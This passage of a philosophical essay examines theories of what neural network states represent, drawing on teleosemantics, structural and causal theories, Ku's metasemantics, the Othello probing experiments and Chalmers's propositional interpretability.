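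We also have to choose the outcome. If the shop wants pairs of cards that customers will buy, the condition that explains its success may be "customers think these go together". Shea's requirement that an outcome be robust and have the right history rules out many candidates, but may leave more than one. Geiger and colleagues note that he has also argued for attributing representations only where they play a central part in how a system generalises. They consider this sensible when we want to predict behaviour on new inputs.

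### What shares the bearer's structure

A map represents a city partly because the points on the map stand in the same relations as the places in the city. Perhaps brains and networks represent in the same way. In a language model's activations, for example, the months form a circle with December between November and January, as in the calendar. A theory based on structure can also explain error, because a map can be accurate in most places and wrong about one street. The theory doesn't require contact with the things represented, which makes it attractive for networks that learn only from text.

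In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the world. Take any structure, such as a set A with a relation R. Take any other set X with the same number of members, and pair them off with a function f. Then define a relation R* on X:

R*(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

X now has the same structure as A because we copied the relation from A to X, just as Curtis-Trudel copied an automaton's rule onto physical types. For example, if we label 12 eggs with the months in any order, and say that one egg "follows" another when its month does, the eggs have the structure of the calendar. So if any relation counts, the circle of months represents the eggs just as well as it represents the months.

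The usual reply is to count only relations that exist before we label anything, such as distance or causation. Shea adds that the system must use the structure. A rat's place cells may resemble a maze in many ways, but a resemblance matters only if the rat uses it, for example to plan a route. These restrictions exclude the eggs but not the 12 notes of the musical scale, which also form a natural cycle. Something besides structure must determine that the circle represents months rather than notes. In the matching circuit, faces and arrows have the same structure, so a theory based on structure alone can't determine which of them the circuit represents.

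### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks we have been asking too much of content. In her view, a computational theory has to specify which mathematical function a mechanism computes. The circuit computes whether two binary values are equal, whether they stand for faces, arrows or anything else. "The faces match" is a *gloss*, which we add to connect the mathematics with what we want to explain, such as how the shop's machine sorts cards. The gloss can change when our question changes, so we needn't decide between Millikan and Neander once and for all.

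This fits the case of faces and arrows well, but it seems to make mistakes depend on us. The frog with the pellet might not have gone wrong if nobody had asked how frogs feed. Egan can reply that a mechanism may fail to compute its function whatever anyone asks, and that once we settle on a question, whether the gloss applies is an objective matter. The pellet is awkward for this reply because the frog's visual mechanism may have computed its function perfectly, and what went wrong involves the frog's needs, which don't depend on our questions either.

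### Ku's two stages

These theories all start from a bearer and look for its content. We could also interpret the whole system at once. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed this as a problem about a man called Karl. Given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts this with Donald Davidson's version, in which the interpreter can use only Karl's behaviour. If the facts about Karl include nothing outside his body, the example of the faces and arrows suggests that even Lewis's problem has no unique solution.

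June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) proposes a solution in the form of a program. Ku wants to specify a goal for AI in terms of what people value, so the program has to find people's values in their brains and also work out what those values are about. It works in two stages:

1. Choose the decision algorithm that matches the causal processes of the brain and best compresses its behaviour, while interpreting the brain charitably. This gives the "syntax" of the brain's states.
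2. Assign content to those states. The simplest ones are sense data, which refer to their own occurrence. All other content comes from logical and causal combinations of these.

Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes the first stage in more detail. A function maps brain states to states of the decision algorithm, and two routes from a brain state to a decision must always agree. This closely resembles the condition for causal abstraction. Since many algorithms could meet this condition, Ku adds criteria for choosing among them. The algorithm should greatly compress the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next. Its probabilities should be coherent, and it should be good at achieving its own goals, including higher-order goals about what to value. It should also explain as much of the brain as possible.

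Compression could help answer the triviality arguments. Putnam's labels for the rock save no space, because the list of labels is as long as the record it describes. But we would have to count the length of the mapping as well as the algorithm. Otherwise a complicated mapping could perform the computation that we credit to the algorithm, as it did in the untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues give the criterion some indirect support by citing evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour short descriptions. A compact account of a task may therefore resemble the method that a learner found.

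Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of adult human brains. The program is also built on an assumption about what kinds of things the world contains. When asked which parts were uncomputable, Ku named only Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and suggested using an approximation to it. The rest would be computable in principle, but would take an absurd amount of computing power. So we should treat the proposal as a definition of what a brain's states mean, not as a method that someone could use on an actual brain.

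### The thermostat

In the discussion that followed Ku's talk on the project, posted in 2021, a commenter asked about a simple thermostat, in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. We can't tell what its goal is until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Nor can we tell whether two identical thermostats have conflicting goals without looking at what they are connected to. The commenter concluded that what a person wants depends on the person's surroundings as well as the brain.

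Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. We refer to external things because of how we reason, not because our states have different kinds of causes from a thermostat's. We should attribute a content such as "the cause of this and that sensory state" to a system only if doing so explains its workings and behaviour better than attributing "this sensory state" does. Reasoning in line with the rules for causal models would be a sign that it does.

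This means that B2 in the matching circuit was about the circuit's own inputs, never about faces or arrows, and its content was the same in both hours. If a more capable machine could check a doubtful card with a second camera, or work out that a dark image meant a broken lamp and not a frown, we might need to say that it was thinking about whatever caused its inputs. That description stays the same in both hours but picks out faces in the first and arrows in the second. Ku uses the term *intension* for, roughly, a function from possible worlds to what an expression refers to in each. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, but their intensions differ. Twin Earth is less puzzling on this view, because the two speakers share an intension but live in different worlds.

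Ku's theory also has an answer to Newman's objection, since its descriptions start from particular sensory states and use causation, not just any relation. But a sensory state has a chain of causes, and "the cause of this" doesn't pick out one of them, which is also a problem for the causal theories. The system would need a more specific description, perhaps "the common cause of what I see and what I hear", which excludes light because light doesn't cause what I hear.

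Chalmers, by contrast, finds it plausible that the thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though he adds that defining such states precisely would take work. If we hold a match under the sensor in a cold room, the thermostat misrepresents the room on Chalmers's reading, whereas on Ku's its sensory state refers only to itself and isn't wrong about anything. Chalmers's reading better explains why the room stays cold, but it relies on our knowledge that the sensor is there to measure the room.

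The commenter wasn't satisfied with Ku's answer, and asked for whom attributing external reference was supposed to be a better explanation. A being that could predict every particle in the brain would have no use for beliefs or desires. One answer, if Ku's criteria work, is that such a being could still calculate which description of the brain was shorter. That wouldn't settle whether the shorter description is what we mean by the content, and Egan would probably say that this depends on what we want explained.

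### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over to the player's colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves almost every time.

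Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Non-linear probes were wrong for about 2% of squares and linear ones for about 20%. The researchers then edited the activations until the probes' output matched a different board, such as one with a particular disc's colour changed. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network wasn't just reproducing move lists from its training.

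Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also worked well once the labels were changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, a disc that stays black is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. The finding changed the account of what the network represents as well as how it encodes it, because "my disc" and "black disc" are different contents.

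The contrast between a network that represents a board and one that represents only regularities in lists of moves is less sharp than it sounds, because the list and the rules together determine the position. Representing the position means treating lists as equivalent if they lead to the same arrangement of discs with the same player to move, since exactly the same games can follow from them. But a network that has to predict only the next move could group lists more coarsely, by which moves are legal now, even though two positions with the same legal moves might allow different moves several turns later.

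Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) found signs of the coarser grouping when they further trained Othello models to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but tended to allow the same next moves as the true board. This doesn't contradict the results of the earlier edits, because Li and colleagues also judged those edits by the next move. A more demanding experiment would change a disc that doesn't affect the next move but should affect later ones. This would be hard to do, because the network also has the original list of moves and might use it to undo the change.

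Even complete success wouldn't show that the network represents discs on a board. We could play the same game with coloured cards in 64 drawers and write down the same lists of moves, and the network would be no different. Many of the training games came from a program that chose legal moves at random, so those games involved no physical board. On a causal theory, the referent might be that program's record of the game. On a teleosemantic theory, training kept whatever helped to predict moves, which depends on the position, not on what the board and discs are made of. For Ku, the network might refer only to the moves it receives. The evidence best supports the modest claim that the network has states about positions in the abstract game, at least as far as these affect the next move.

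### Do a language model's words refer?

The same question arises for models trained on human writing. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other. It may keep up a conversation about the weather, but if one of the people describes an attacking bear and asks for help, the octopus can't work out what to do, because it has never connected the word "bear" with the animal.

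Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that this requires more of the octopus than we require of people. Most of us know little about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and the one thing we think we know, that he was the first to discover certain axioms of arithmetic, is probably false. Our use of "Peano" still refers to him because it goes back through other speakers to people who knew him. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's use of "Peano" might refer to him for the same reason.

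The argument is weakest on what it takes to join such a chain. On the usual account, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, so a parrot that repeats "Peano" may not be referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen claim to have shown only that a lack of direct contact with the world doesn't rule out language models meeting this standard, not that the models do meet it. Many current models also process images and operate software, so they aren't limited to text, but a camera by itself doesn't determine which cause is the referent.

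Another suggestion is that a model's words refer only as the words in a library book do, because people gave them their meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that if a model makes up a name for something and keeps using it, no earlier human use can supply the reference. Either the name doesn't refer, or the model contributes something itself, which might include beliefs and intentions.

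This debate is mostly about the words a model produces, and settling it wouldn't tell us what the model's inner states are about. "France" in a model's answer could refer to France through a chain of speakers, even if nothing inside the model represented the country. The directions that Gurnee and colleagues swapped inside Claude were each tied to a word, so their labels came from us. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" one changed the answers to several kinds of question, which suggests that the direction does more than prepare the model to say a word. This is evidence about the direction's role, but we have to add a theory of reference to conclude that it is about a country in Europe.

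### From concepts to propositions

A direction for "France" also isn't a claim about France. Chalmers argues that researchers need to find *propositional attitudes*, such as the belief or the desire that something is the case. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a system's relation to it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in an AI system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the proposition, we also need to know the attitude, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war.

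Chalmers calls research of this kind *propositional interpretability*. Its central challenge is *thought logging*, or recording all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log might include degrees of belief and *suppositions*, which a system adopts only to see what would follow. Chalmers expects researchers will have to refine the everyday categories, and uses "generalised propositional attitudes" for states such as a mouse's map of places, which isn't built like a sentence but can still be accurate or inaccurate. The wider term also lets researchers discuss an AI system's goals and its model of the world without first deciding whether it has a mind.

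The Othello probes already decode more than concepts, since "this square holds my disc" is true or false. But the edits don't show which attitude the network has. It may treat the position as the actual one, or it may only be working out what would follow if it were. That distinction might not apply to the network, because all it does is continue lists. In a system that acts, we could look for the distinction in the effects of an edit. Inserting "the door is open" as a belief should make the system try to walk through, while inserting it as a goal should make the system try to open the door.

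Some attitudes would be missing from a log of activations. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active now, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive, such as our belief while asleep that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, the occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights. Researchers can look for dispositional attitudes by editing the weights and asking the model questions, but as Makelov and colleagues showed, such an edit can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.
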